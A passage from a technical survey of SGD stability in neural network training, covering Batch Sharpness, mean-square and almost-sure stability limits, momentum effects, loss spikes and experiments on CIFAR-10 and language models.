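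### What SDEs and noisy GD leave out

In the one-dimensional example, the minibatch gradient is h_Bθ, so the noise variance is Σ(θ) = s²θ². The SDE with this position-dependent noise is

dθ = −hθ dt + √η sθ dW.

Under this equation E[θ²] changes at the rate (−2h + ηs²)E[θ²], so the SDE is mean-square stable when ηs² < 2h. GD with added noise of fixed variance is stable when ηh² < 2h. Compared with the exact condition, the SDE omits the h² term, which comes from finite steps, and noisy GD omits the s² term, which comes from the difference between batches.

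An SDE with the correct Σ(θ) accounts for the variance of the minibatch Hessians, because near an interpolating minimum Σ(θ) is the covariance of the product of H_B and the displacement from the minimum. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that SDEs cannot describe where SGD settles, because they typically ignore everything about the minibatch Hessians except their mean. That is true of an SDE with a constant Σ. The SDE with the correct Σ(θ) has a different error, which is that its stability condition omits h². This matters little when the standard deviation of the curvature across minibatches is much larger than its mean. For s² = 10h², the exact limit on ηh is 0.18 and the SDE's is 0.2.

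One of their own experiments supports this reading. They compared SGD at batch size 16 with three versions of noisy GD. Two added Gaussian noise, one with equal strength in all directions and the other with only the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance, and neither kept the full-batch sharpness well below 2/η as SGD did. The third, which gave every example a random Gaussian weight at each step, did reproduce SGD's behaviour. If the weights have the same covariance as minibatch sampling, this is the same as simulating the SDE in steps of size η. Σ(θ) therefore retains the variation of the Hessians, and the SDE's error comes from making the steps infinitely short.

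### Five limits for one network

In the two-parameter network with y = x, suppose that x² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability and that SGD uses one example per step. Near a minimum with sharpness S, each step multiplies the error p = uv − 1 by 1 − ηSx². The minibatch curvature has mean S and variance 0.25S², so the condition for mean-square stability is 1.25ηS < 2.

| Condition | Limit on ηS | Question it answers |
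|---|---|---|
| Every batch is stable | 1.33 | Does every step bring SGD closer, whichever example it uses? |
| Batch Sharpness is below 2/η | 1.43 | Does a step, on average, lower the loss on its own batch? |
| Mean-square stability | 1.6 | Does the squared error, averaged over runs, shrink? |
| Sharpness is below 2/η | 2 | Does full-batch GD return to the minimum? |
| Almost-sure stability | 2.67 | Does nearly every single run of SGD return? |

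All five limits would be 2 if x² were the same for every example. The SDE's mean-square limit in this example is 8, five times the true limit, and nearly every path of the SDE returns to the minimum at any step size.

At ηS = 1.8, GD multiplies the error by −0.8 at each step and converges. SGD multiplies it by 0.1 or −1.7. A typical run draws each factor about equally often, so its error shrinks to 17% of its size every two steps. But the average squared error grows by 45% per step. After ten steps it is 41 times its starting value, and nearly all of that comes from the one run in 1,024 that drew x² = 1.5 every time, whose squared error has grown about 41,000-fold.

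Almost-sure stability therefore predicts where a typical run ends, and mean-square stability measures how far rare runs stray. When ηS is between 2 and 2.67, GD cannot settle at the minimum, but a typical run of SGD that starts close enough does. The almost-sure limit on ηS comes from the average of ln|1 − ηSx²|, the same kind of average that determines whether SGD gets trapped at a saddle.

With many parameters, the factors 1 − ηSx² become random matrices, and the average logarithm becomes the long-run growth rate of their product, called a Lyapunov exponent. *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (Chemnitz and Engel, 2025) proves that if this exponent is negative at an interpolating minimum, SGD has a positive probability of converging to a point in any neighbourhood of that minimum, whereas if it is positive, there is some neighbourhood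 where SGD has zero probability of converging to any point.

The theorem covers scalar regression with batches of one example and a random starting point. It also requires the gradients of the network's output on the training examples to be linearly independent at every interpolating minimum. The two-parameter network fails this requirement because its output gradients x(v, u) are all parallel, but its linear limit of 2.67 follows directly from the law of large numbers. Chemnitz and Engel note that the theorem does not extend easily to classification with cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. They suggest tracking the exponent during training as SGD's counterpart to sharpness, and leave its behaviour to future work.

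### Batch Sharpness in trained networks

Training does not start at a minimum, so a criterion for networks has to be measurable anywhere on the path. Andreyev and Beneventano proposed Batch Sharpness, which is

E[g_BᵀH_Bg_B] / E[‖g_B‖²],

where g_B is the minibatch gradient and both averages run over batches. A second-order expansion shows what it measures. A step changes the loss on its own batch by −η‖g_B‖² + (η²/2)g_BᵀH_Bg_B, so the average change is negative exactly when Batch Sharpness is below 2/η.

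They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared-error loss. Batch Sharpness rose early in training, reached 2/η and stayed close to it while the loss kept falling. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability. They found the same level for every batch size and step size they tried, and the same pattern on 32,000 CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

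The full-batch sharpness stopped rising when Batch Sharpness reached 2/η, then stayed level or fell. It settled below 2/η, and lower for smaller batches. Above a critical batch size that depends on η, it settled near the value for full-batch GD. It also depended on the run's history, settling lower after a mid-run cut in the step size than in a run that had used the smaller step from the start.

Now and then SGD drew a series of batches with unusually high curvature and overshot. Batch Sharpness and the loss spiked and fell back, and then the curvature resumed its rise. Andreyev and Beneventano triggered the same kind of spike by raising the step size or shrinking the batch mid-run, even though the full-batch sharpness was below the new 2/η.

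These experiments cover only image classification with squared error and plain SGD. In that setting, they are good evidence that Batch Sharpness, unlike full-batch sharpness, shows when curvature begins to limit training.

### Does crossing 2/η make SGD unstable?

Andreyev and Beneventano also offer a proof linking Batch Sharpness to instability. In their Theorem 1, they assume that η is at most 2/S and claim that there is an absolute constant c such that, whenever Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η + cη, the average squared minibatch gradient grows exponentially and SGD leaves the region.

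The two-parameter network is a counterexample. Near an interpolating minimum with sharpness S, its Batch Sharpness is S·E[x⁶]/E[x⁴] = (1.75/1.25)S = 1.4S. At a minimum with ηS = 1.5, the condition η ≤ 2/S holds and Batch Sharpness is 2.1/η. This exceeds 2/η + cη for any c once η is small enough, and the network has such minima for every small η because its sharpness is unbounded. But each step multiplies the error by 0.25 or −1.25, so the average squared minibatch gradient is multiplied by (0.0625 + 1.5625)/2 ≈ 0.81, a 19% decrease per step. A one-dimensional parabola with minibatch curvatures 0.5S and 1.5S gives the same numbers, so the network's flat direction is not the cause.

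The proof is wrong because one of its identities omits the term 2∇LᵀH∇L. That term is negligible where minibatch gradients are much longer than the full gradient, but not at an interpolating minimum, because the minibatch gradients vanish there together with the full one. In the example, the average squared minibatch gradient is only 1.25 times the squared full gradient.

At ηS = 1.5, the loss on the batch just used rises by 19% on average, while the loss over the whole training set falls by 19%. A step can overshoot on its own batch and still reduce the loss on others. In one dimension, at an interpolating minimum, Batch Sharpness is E[h_B³]/E[h_B²], which is at least (h² + s²)/h by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Batch Sharpness therefore reaches 2/η no later than mean-square stability fails. Crossing 2/η is necessary for mean-square instability in this setting, whereas under the theorem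 it would be sufficient.

Label noise narrows the difference. If the noise is symmetric and independent of x, Batch Sharpness exactly at the minimum is 1.25S, which reaches 2/η at the mean-square limit, ηS = 1.6. But SGD fluctuates around the minimum, which brings Batch Sharpness closer to 1.4S. Averaging the numerator and denominator separately over small fluctuations gives a ratio that reaches 2/η at ηS of about 1.44, where the fluctuations are still bounded.

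Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) also later changed the definition of Batch Sharpness, in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, to the average of the ratio g_BᵀH_Bg_B/‖g_B‖² instead of the ratio of the averages. In the two-parameter network this gives S rather than 1.4S, so the limit on ηS is 2 rather than 1.43. The mean-square limit of 1.6 lies between the two. The definitions agree for large batches, where all batches have nearly the same curvature, but for single examples the choice of definition matters.

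### Why full-batch sharpness settles lower

Andreyev and Beneventano left open how far below 2/η the full-batch sharpness settles. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for the gap by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations for GD. As before, x is the displacement along the top eigenvector, y the excess of the sharpness over 2/η, α the strength of progressive sharpening and β = ‖∇S‖². With minibatch noise ζ of variance σᵤ² along the top eigenvector, the equations become

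x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ,

y → y + η(α − βx²/2).

Now suppose that training has reached a statistical equilibrium, in which the averages of y and x² no longer change. The equation for y then requires E[x²] = 2α/β, however strong the noise is. Squaring the equation for x and treating x² and y as uncorrelated gives

E[x²] = (1 + ηȳ)² E[x²] + η²σᵤ²,

where ȳ is the average of y. If ηȳ is small, the solution is ȳ = −ηβσᵤ²/(4α), so the sharpness settles below 2/η by

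ΔS = ηβσᵤ²/(4α).

Self-stabilisation needs oscillations of a certain size to cancel progressive sharpening. In GD, instability produces all of the oscillation, so the sharpness stays around 2/η. In SGD, the noise produces part of it, and the sharpness settles below 2/η, where the landscape damps the oscillation just enough to offset the noise. Stronger progressive sharpening requires larger oscillations, so the noise matters less and the sharpness settles closer to 2/η.

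The formula also connects to mean-square stability. Suppose that the noise has a fixed part with variance σ₀² and a part from batch-to-batch variation in curvature, with variance s²x². Inserting σᵤ² = σ₀² + s²·2α/β gives

ΔS = ηβσ₀²/(4α) + ηs²/2.

At an interpolating minimum σ₀ is zero, so the gap is ηs²/2, which is how far the mean-square limit lies below 2/η when s² is small. The gap is usually larger in a network that is still training, because its minibatch gradients do not vanish.

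Liao and colleagues prove that SGD stays close to the noisy equations for a limited number of steps. Their proof assumes an upper limit on the noise as well as the conditions of the GD theory, including the restrictive one that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η. The formula for ΔS also assumes that the Hessian, α and β stay constant during the equilibrium, that x² and y are nearly uncorrelated, and that ∇S points along flat directions of the loss.

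### Does the gap follow a power law?

Since σᵤ² is proportional to 1/B, the formula predicts that the gap is also proportional to 1/B, as long as α and β do not depend on the batch size. Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. For a fully connected tanh network, the sharpness settled at 190.8 with batches of 50, at 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and at 207.8 with full-batch GD. They measured the gap from the GD value and plotted it against batch size on logarithmic axes. The fitted line had a slope of −1.27 (R² = 0.98), compared with the predicted slope of −1.

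The measured noise variance σᵤ² fell with a slope of −1.21, so most of the excess slope comes from the noise rather than from the theory of the gap. Drawing batches without replacement from only 5,000 images explains some of the excess, because it makes the expected slope about −1.07 over this range. Liao and colleagues did not confirm the absolute size of the gap, because the prediction was sensitive to how they measured α. Instead, they rescaled βσᵤ² to match the gap at a batch size of 50, and it then followed the gap at the other four batch sizes.

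Andreyev and Beneventano had earlier reported that no power law fits the gap. In their runs, plots of 2/η minus the full-batch sharpness against batch size on logarithmic axes were not straight for any architecture. Part of the disagreement comes from how the gap is defined. The tanh network's gap would be 9.2 at a batch size of 50 and negative at 1,000 if it were measured from 2/η, and no power law can describe a gap that changes sign. The same runs give a nearly straight line when the gap is measured from the GD value.

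The two results also differ on whether the landscape stays the same when the batch size changes. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that a calculation at fixed parameters gives a power law, but that runs with different batch sizes end up on different parts of the surface. In the formula, α and β would then vary with B. Experiments by Liao and colleagues suggest that this variation was mild for one small network over a 20-fold range of batch sizes, but a universal law would need stronger evidence.

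Even with constant α and β, the power law breaks down when the gap is large. Liao and colleagues found a gap of 71 for a convolutional network with batches of 50, so η times the gap is 0.71, too large for the small-gap approximation. When the same balance solved without that approximation gives a gap of 71, the power law gives only about 46. If η²σᵤ² exceeds 2α/β, the balance has no solution. The noise alone then makes the oscillation too large for progressive sharpening to offset, and the sharpness keeps falling until α, β or the noise changes.

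### Momentum

Momentum raises the stability threshold of full-batch GD to 2(1 + μ)/η, where μ is the momentum coefficient. Andreyev and colleagues found the opposite effect for small batches. They trained networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and saw Batch Sharpness settle at about 2(1 − μ)/η with batches of up to about 16 examples, and at about 2(1 + μ)/η with large batches. For μ = 0.9, these levels are 0.2/η and 3.8/η. The transition between them was broad and included the batch sizes that practitioners commonly use on CIFAR-10.

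The one-dimensional model accounts for both levels. With momentum, a step gives θ_next = (1 + μ − ηh_B)θ − μθ_prev, where θ_prev is the previous value of θ. Following the averages of θ² and θθ_prev and asking when they neither grow nor shrink gives the stability condition

ηs²/(1 − μ) + ηh²/(1 + μ) < 2h.

Momentum therefore amplifies the instability caused by differences between batches and weakens the instability caused by overshooting the average surface. In the two-parameter example, μ = 0.9 lowers the limit on ηS from 1.6 to 0.66 at batch size 1 and raises it from 1.98 to 3.3 at batch size 32.

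The factor 1/(1 − μ) appears because momentum carries each gradient into later steps, so its total contribution is scaled by η(1 + μ + μ² + …) = η/(1 − μ). Andreyev and colleagues accordingly found that small-batch SGD with momentum and step size η reached about the same full-batch sharpness as plain SGD with step size η/(1 − μ), although the two runs followed different paths. For Nesterov momentum, the small-batch level was the same, but the large-batch level was 2(1 + μ)/(η(1 + 2μ)), about 1.36/η for μ = 0.9. Nesterov runs reached their large-batch level at a batch size nearly ten times smaller.

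Andreyev and colleagues have not proved that Batch Sharpness is a stability criterion for SGD with momentum, and treat it as an empirical indicator. When they made small changes during training that should destabilise it, such as raising η, the loss spiked, which suggests that SGD with momentum also trains near a stability limit.

### When one batch is unstable

All the linear criteria describe small displacements from a minimum. Once a displacement has grown, higher-order terms of the loss determine whether it keeps growing. For GD, *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) derives an exact criterion, in any number of dimensions, for when the iterates oscillate stably around a minimum, based on higher derivatives of the loss. Such an oscillation can persist around a linearly unstable minimum, and GD still converges to that minimum once the step size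 decays.

For SGD, Mulayoff and Stich proved that a single unstable batch can make the nonlinear dynamics diverge in expectation, even if the average over batches looks stable. The probability of drawing one particular batch n times in a row shrinks exponentially with n. If the error grows exponentially during such a streak, as in the linear model, the average squared error stays bounded when the probabilities shrink faster than the squared errors grow. But if the loss steepens faster than a parabola away from the minimum, the error can grow faster than exponentially, and the streak then dominates the average, however rare it is. They also proved that if every batch is linearly stable, the nonlinear dynamics are stable in expectation. In the two-parameter example, this condition corresponds to the lowest limit in the table, ηS < 1.33.

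Above that limit, divergence is possible in general but not inevitable. In the two-parameter network the nonlinear terms act as a brake. A step on an example with input x changes u² + v² by

ηx²p(p(ηx²(u² + v²) − 4) − 4).

If ηx²(u² + v²) is below 4, the step lowers u² + v² whenever |p| is large. For example, with η = 0.1, u² + v² = 15 and p = 2, a step on x² = 1.5 lowers u² + v² to 12.75. This reduces ηS from 1.5 to 1.275, where no example is unstable near a minimum. The run that seemed about to diverge instead moves to a flatter part of the surface.

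### How likely a large spike is

Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated how often this happens in a two-layer linear network with n hidden units, trained on one example at a time with every label equal to zero. The case n = 1 is the two-parameter network with y = 0. They define a large spike as an event in which the loss reaches order n/η, the level at which a single step changes the curvature by an amount of order 1.

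Let λ be the curvature for an input of 1, so an example with input x has curvature λx². If ηλx² is below 2 for every example, the error shrinks at every step and no spike can occur. If ηλx² exceeds 2 for some example but never exceeds 4, the outcome depends on the average of ln|1 − ηλx²|, which also determines almost-sure stability. When this average is positive, a large spike is almost certain. When it is negative, a typical error dies out, but the probability that it grows by a factor M before doing so falls only like M^(−ϑ), where ϑ is the positive number at which the average of |1 − ηλx²|^ϑ equals 1.

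The same equation gives the index of the power-law tails in linear regression, and ϑ = 2 is the limit of mean-square stability. In the two-parameter example, ϑ is about 3.1 at ηS = 1.5, exactly 2 at ηS = 1.6 and about 1.25 at ηS = 1.8. The chance that an error grows 100-fold before it dies out is therefore of the order of one in a million at ηS = 1.5 and 0.3% at ηS = 1.8. Large spikes can still occur when SGD is mean-square stable, but they are rare.

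Full-batch GD is a poor guide to when SGD spikes. In one of Gess and Heydecker's examples, η is 0.3, the curvature is 4/3, and the inputs are 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. GD converges without a spike because the curvature is below its threshold of 1.59. But each SGD step multiplies the error by 0.6 or −2.6. The average logarithm of the multiplier's absolute value is 0.076, which is positive, so a large spike is almost certain. With other data, GD spikes and SGD does so only occasionally.

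Higher curvature can also make spikes rarer. For a dataset with inputs 1, 0.5 and 0.9, Gess and Heydecker found ϑ = 0.38 at a curvature of 2.60/η, 0.10 at 3.14/η and 0.32 at 3.95/η, so spikes are most likely at the middle value. At that curvature, the probability of a large spike is still about 25% in a network with 10¹² hidden units, because a power law with such a small exponent falls very slowly with width.

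Gess and Heydecker proved that in this model a large drop in curvature without a spike is exponentially unlikely. They also showed that using each example k times in a row divides ϑ by k, which makes spikes more likely, and they suggest doing this to steer training towards flatter minima. The model leaves out label noise, and in the two-parameter network label noise lowers the sharpness steadily without spikes. The proof therefore applies to networks that fit their data exactly, and it covers ReLU networks only for a special asymmetric initialisation.

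## How do experiments tell the effects of landscape, step size and noise apart?

Training runs of the same network with different step sizes or batch sizes are hard to compare, because they soon reach different parts of the loss surface, each with its own curvature and noise. Researchers therefore try to change one factor while holding the others fixed. They change a setting partway through a run, replace the minibatch noise with artificial noise, remove the noise altogether, or train on a simplified loss with constant curvature.

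### Changing the step size or batch size in mid-run

SGD with a constant step size η can oscillate for two reasons. In a noise-driven oscillation, each minibatch pushes the parameters in a different direction, and the constant step size keeps them from settling. In a curvature-driven oscillation, the curvature is at the stability limit, so the steps repeatedly overshoot the bottom of the valley. The loss curve can look the same in both cases, and the ratio (∇LᵀH∇L + tr(HΣ))/‖∇L‖², which Andreyev and Beneventano call the gradient-noise interaction, is near 2/η in both.

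The two kinds of oscillation respond differently to a larger step. On a parabola with curvature 1 and gradient noise of variance 1, SGD with η = 0.1 fluctuates around the minimum with a standard deviation of 0.23. Doubling η raises this to 0.33, and the fluctuations stay at the new size. Now suppose that GD with η = 0.5 has settled in the two-parameter network near a minimum with sharpness 3.76, just below the threshold of 4. Raising η by 10% lowers the threshold to 3.64, so small deviations from the minimum grow by 7% per step. The loss rises until the parameters have moved to a flatter minimum, then falls.

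Beneventano (2026), in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, uses this difference as a test. The experimenter saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters partway through training, and restarts from it with a slightly larger step size or a slightly smaller batch. The experimenter then compares this altered run with one that continues unchanged. A somewhat larger wobble in the altered run points to noise. If the loss spikes only in the altered run, and SGD then settles on a different part of the surface, training was close to a stability limit.

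Andreyev and Beneventano applied the test to networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. They doubled the step size, which halves 2/η, at an earlier or a later point in training. The gradient-noise interaction had already reached 2/η at both points. The loss spiked only at the later point, when Batch Sharpness (the average curvature of each minibatch loss along its own gradient) was above the new threshold. At the earlier point, Batch Sharpness was still below it. Reducing the batch size, which raises Batch Sharpness without changing the threshold, gave the same pattern.

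The opposite changes, cutting the step size or enlarging the batch, caused no spikes. Batch Sharpness rose again until it reached 2/η, though after a cut in the step size it first fell for a while, which the researchers found counterintuitive and could not fully explain.

They also made CIFAR-10 easier by moving its ten classes apart until a linear classifier could separate them. The network then had little to learn, and the sharpness hardly rose. The gradient-noise interaction still settled at 2/η, and each time they lowered or raised the step size η, it moved to the new 2/η while the sharpness stayed the same. In this run, noise drove the oscillation without any adjustment of the curvature.

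Changing the batch size is especially informative because at that moment it leaves the full-batch loss surface unchanged, so a spike that follows cannot come from the full-batch sharpness crossing 2/η. For example, if x² in the two-parameter network is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, a minimum with ηS = 1.8 is mean-square stable with 32 examples per step but unstable with one, although S is the same.

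Andreyev and colleagues repeated the test with a momentum of 0.9, batches of 16 and η = 0.004. At step 75,000 they raised the step size to 0.0067, raised the momentum to 0.95, or cut the batch size. Each change made the loss spike, and Batch Sharpness then settled near its new level. For small batches that level is 2(1 − μ)/η, so it falls from 50 to 30 with the larger step size and to 25 with the larger momentum. With large batches, more momentum raises the level, so the momentum change should be harmless.

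A spike shows only that the limit lies between the old setting and the new one, so a test that doubles the step size locates the limit to within a factor of two. Other measures of curvature also rise during training and would pass the same before-and-after comparison. For example, the mean-square limit also tightens when the batch shrinks. So the tests are strong evidence against the gradient-noise interaction and the full-batch sharpness as criteria for SGD, but weaker evidence that Batch Sharpness is exactly the right one.

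### Swapping the noise

Mid-run changes alter the strength of the noise but not its structure. To test the effect of structure, Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at batch size 16 with three kinds of noisy GD. Giving the examples random Gaussian weights kept the sharpness well below 2/η, as SGD did. Isotropic noise did not, nor did diagonal noise, which is independent across parameters.

Andreyev and Beneventano conclude that the noise must preserve the variation of the Hessian between minibatches, and write that injected noise fails even when its covariance matches SGD's. But neither of the versions that failed has SGD's covariance, because both discard the correlations between parameters, which the random weights keep. The experiment instead shows that the correlations in Σ matter.

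The two-parameter network gives one reason they could matter. When x is 1 or −1, the labels have noise of variance σ², and each step uses one example, the minibatch noise at a minimum points across the valley. SGD drifts to the flattest minimum, where the sharpness is 2.

Diagonal noise has the same variances as before, σ²v² for u and σ²u² for v, but the two components are drawn independently, so part of the noise now points along the valley. On average the imbalance u² − v² still shrinks by a fraction η²σ² per step, as under SGD, but each step also adds a random change with variance 8η²σ². For small η, the two effects balance when the imbalance has a typical size of 2 and the sharpness is typically about 2.8. Isotropic noise doesn't shrink the imbalance to this order in η, so the imbalance wanders away from zero until the sharpness approaches 2/η.

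In this example the curvature is the same for every batch, so the difference comes entirely from the direction of the noise. In a real network, replacing the noise changes both its direction and how it varies with the curvature, and this kind of experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also tests only the noise, since the loss and step size are the same in every run. The Gaussian weights reproduced SGD's behaviour, so the exact shape of the noise distribution seems to matter little here. Li, Malladi and Arora had similarly found that Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance gave nearly the same test accuracy as SGD.

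### Removing the noise

If minibatch noise were essential to SGD's success, full-batch GD would do worse however carefully one tuned it. You et al. (2020) reported that full-batch GD could not match SGD even with long training. But in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping et al. (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 training images in every step and reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, comparable to a strong SGD baseline.

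Ordinary full-batch GD had trained poorly and ended in sharp regions. The successful version needed more steps, aggressive gradient clipping and explicit regularisation, which adds penalties to the loss. Like the SGD baseline, it also changed the images at random, which makes the gradient random even with full batches. Geiping and colleagues therefore ran a version without these changes, so every gradient was exact, and its accuracy still exceeded 95%.

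One penalty considered in these experiments is η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradients. Backward error analysis gives this penalty for shuffled SGD with small steps. In the two-parameter network with label noise, the penalty at a minimum is (η/4)(σ²/B)(u² + v²), which is smallest where the minimum is flattest. In the time of one step, gradient flow on the penalised loss shrinks the imbalance by a fraction η²σ²/B. To leading order, label noise shrinks it at the same rate under SGD. A method without noise can therefore reproduce SGD's drift along the valley, but it leaves out the fluctuations across the valley.

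The comparison holds the network and the data fixed but changes the number of steps, the clipping and the regularisation along with the noise. It proves that noise is not necessary for high accuracy on this task, but it does not measure how much the noise alone contributes. Equal accuracy also does not mean that the two methods follow similar paths or reach similar parameters. Each full-batch step took so much computation that the method has no practical advantage.

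Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, reduced the noise in language model training without removing it. For each of five text datasets, they found the largest batch size that kept the final loss within 0.3% of the best value. This batch size was largest for FineWeb (general web text) and smallest for OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages), so how much noise one can remove without harm depends on the data.

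### Freezing the landscape

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept the noise and the finite steps but replaced the loss with local approximations. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, using the Adam optimiser rather than plain SGD. They used batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, tuned the step size separately for each batch size, and decayed it during training.

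In one experiment, researchers saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training. From each checkpoint they trained for another 10% on an approximate loss, with the same optimiser state and step-size schedule as the original run, and then measured the true loss of the resulting parameters.

The first approximation keeps the cross-entropy loss but linearises the network at the checkpoint, so the change in output is proportional to the change in the parameters. The second also replaces the loss with a quadratic, so the curvature is constant. Its curvature matrix is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a part of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues.

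For the two-parameter network with squared error, the two approximations are the same. They replace the curved valley uv = 1 with a straight one and fix the sharpness at its checkpoint value. SGD still oscillates across this valley but never moves along it towards flatter minima, and an oscillation that starts to grow keeps growing. Any failure of the approximation therefore comes from changes in the landscape.

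Meterez and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate as long as it was within 10% of the actual fall in loss since the checkpoint. The table shows how long the predictions remained accurate, as a percentage of the training run. The maximum is 10, because each test covered 10% of training.

| Batch size | Approximation | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
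| 1 | Linearised network | 0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearised network | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10 |

Both approximations failed almost immediately early in training. Meterez and colleagues suggest that higher-order terms of the loss are important in that phase, and they leave a full explanation to future work. The linearised network differs from the real run only in how the output depends on the parameters, so its early failure implies that the network's response to a parameter change itself changes quickly in that phase. Later, the linearised network stayed accurate for longer than the quadratic because of the shape of the cross-entropy loss. With a batch size of 1 and a start at 70%, for example, it lasted 4.5% of training,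 compared with 1.0% for the quadratic.

The approximations may predict the loss well near the end because the step size was shrinking and the parameters moved less, so their accuracy there does not prove that the landscape itself becomes quadratic. In runs with a constant step size, the approximations followed the real loss very poorly, which Meterez and colleagues tentatively attribute to training near the stability limit. They also measured the loss at a running average of the parameters over the last 4% of tokens. Averaging removes most of the fast oscillation, so this test is more about the slow path than the individual steps.

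A quadratic model of the loss has fixed curvature, so it cannot reproduce any movement towards lower curvature caused by noise. Because the quadratic works well late on, Meterez and colleagues infer that this effect of noise is fairly weak by the end of training. Their inference applies to runs with a decaying step size, in which the curvature began to rise again as the steps shrank.

### Changing step size and batch size together

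With the quadratic approximation, experimenters can also find out which effect sets the stability limit. Overshooting on the average surface depends on η, while instability from differences between batches depends mainly on η/B, because a larger batch averages the differences away. Raising η alone moves a run closer to both limits, but varying η and B in different combinations separates the two effects.

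Suppose that in the two-parameter network x² is 100 for one example in 100 and zero for the rest, so its mean is still 1. A minimum with sharpness S is then mean-square stable if ηS(1 + 99/B) < 2. Suppose also that one run uses a small batch and another a large one, and that both are slightly inside this limit.

| Change | B = 4, ηS = 0.07 | B = 4,096, ηS = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Double η | Unstable | Unstable |
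| Double both η and B | Stable | Unstable |
| Halve B | Unstable | Stable |

Doubling η destabilises both runs, so it cannot identify the cause. The other two changes give opposite results because noise limits the first run and step size limits the second.

Meterez and colleagues applied this idea to their language model. They built the quadratic at each checkpoint and froze the scaling factors that Adam uses to adjust each parameter's step. They then trained with 25 combinations of η and B, multiplying each of the two by a factor between ¼ and 4, and ran every combination with 10 random orderings of the data. For batch size 1, which cannot shrink, they tried 15 combinations. Each run lasted 10% of the original token budget unless it diverged first. They counted a run as divergent when its loss reached 100, and cutoffs between 10 and 100,000 gave almost the same results.

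At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and unstable settings followed a line of constant η/B, as expected if noise causes the instability. At 1,024 the boundary was at a fixed η, so the step size was the cause. Halving η made every checkpoint stable, so η had been at most twice the stability limit. Runs with a constant step size and a batch size of 1,024 were close to both the noise limit and the step-size limit.

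Some results did not fit mean-square theory, under which reducing η at a fixed η/B can never cause instability. In a few cases, halving both η and B made a stable setting unstable. Meterez and colleagues suggest that SGD in these cases was stable in typical runs, although rare runs made the average squared error grow.

Meterez and colleagues removed the 1% of sequences with the largest scaled curvature. Without this step, nearly every setting diverged. Adam's scaling factors allow large steps for parameters that rarely receive a gradient, such as those for rare tokens. In real training the factors adjust when the token returns, but in this test they could not, so a single rare sequence could make the loss explode. The removed sequences also contribute strongly to the differences between batches, so a different cutoff could move the noise limit.

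### What varying only the step size can miss

Cai and colleagues asked the same question at the same time, but varied only the step size η. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They expanded the loss to second order using the full Hessian, including its negative eigenvalues. Because displacements grow along directions of negative curvature, this model diverges for every step size, although real training is stable. They call this situation the edge of convexity.

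To isolate the instability that depends on step size, they added just enough upward curvature in every direction to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. They then simulated a fixed number of steps from the checkpoint with a range of step sizes, using the same sequence of batches each time. The estimated stability limit is the smallest step size at which the parameters move further than a set cutoff. At one checkpoint, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual step size and diverged at 1.2 times. The limit was close to the actual step size at many checkpoints, and for most of the middle of training in two residual networks trained by SGD on CIFAR-10.

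Training moved away from this limit after a large enough cut in the step size. After a modest cut, the curvature sometimes rose until the new step size was again at the limit. Runs with much too large a step size stayed far above the limit. At a peak step size of 0.04, the estimated limit was on average about a tenth of the actual step size, and the final loss was worse. Real training therefore does not necessarily diverge when the quadratic model is unstable.

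Cai and colleagues found no such limit at small batch sizes. After the early phase, their simulations stayed bounded at every step size they tried. The limit tended to appear at a larger batch size for datasets on which larger batches still gave nearly the best final loss.

Meterez and colleagues argue that the simulations, of at most 50 steps, are too short to detect noise-driven instability at small batch sizes. In their own set-up, a test covering 10% of training takes about 4,600 steps at batch size 64, so 50 steps would be about 1% of it. In the example with rare large inputs, if one doubles η in the run with B = 4, the error changes only when a batch contains one of those inputs, and about 13% of runs would draw none in 50 steps. In a run that draws only one, the error grows by a factor of 2.5, which a generous cutoff would miss. The objection is convincing for small batches, and the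 two groups' results agree for large ones.

Two studies disagree about the size of negative curvature. Cai and colleagues estimate that, after the warm-up phase, the most negative eigenvalue is less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. Both groups applied Adam's scaling factors before measuring. Meterez and colleagues trace the largest outliers to one type of layer and suspect that nearly inactive neurons cause them. The disagreement may come from the models or from the estimation methods. Cai and colleagues use an iterative search that can miss a direction if its starting vector barely overlaps with it. If the larger values are right, the convex quadratic omits a substantial part of the landscape at the batch size where it predicts the loss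 for longest.

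## Which theories keep all three at once, and what do they give up?

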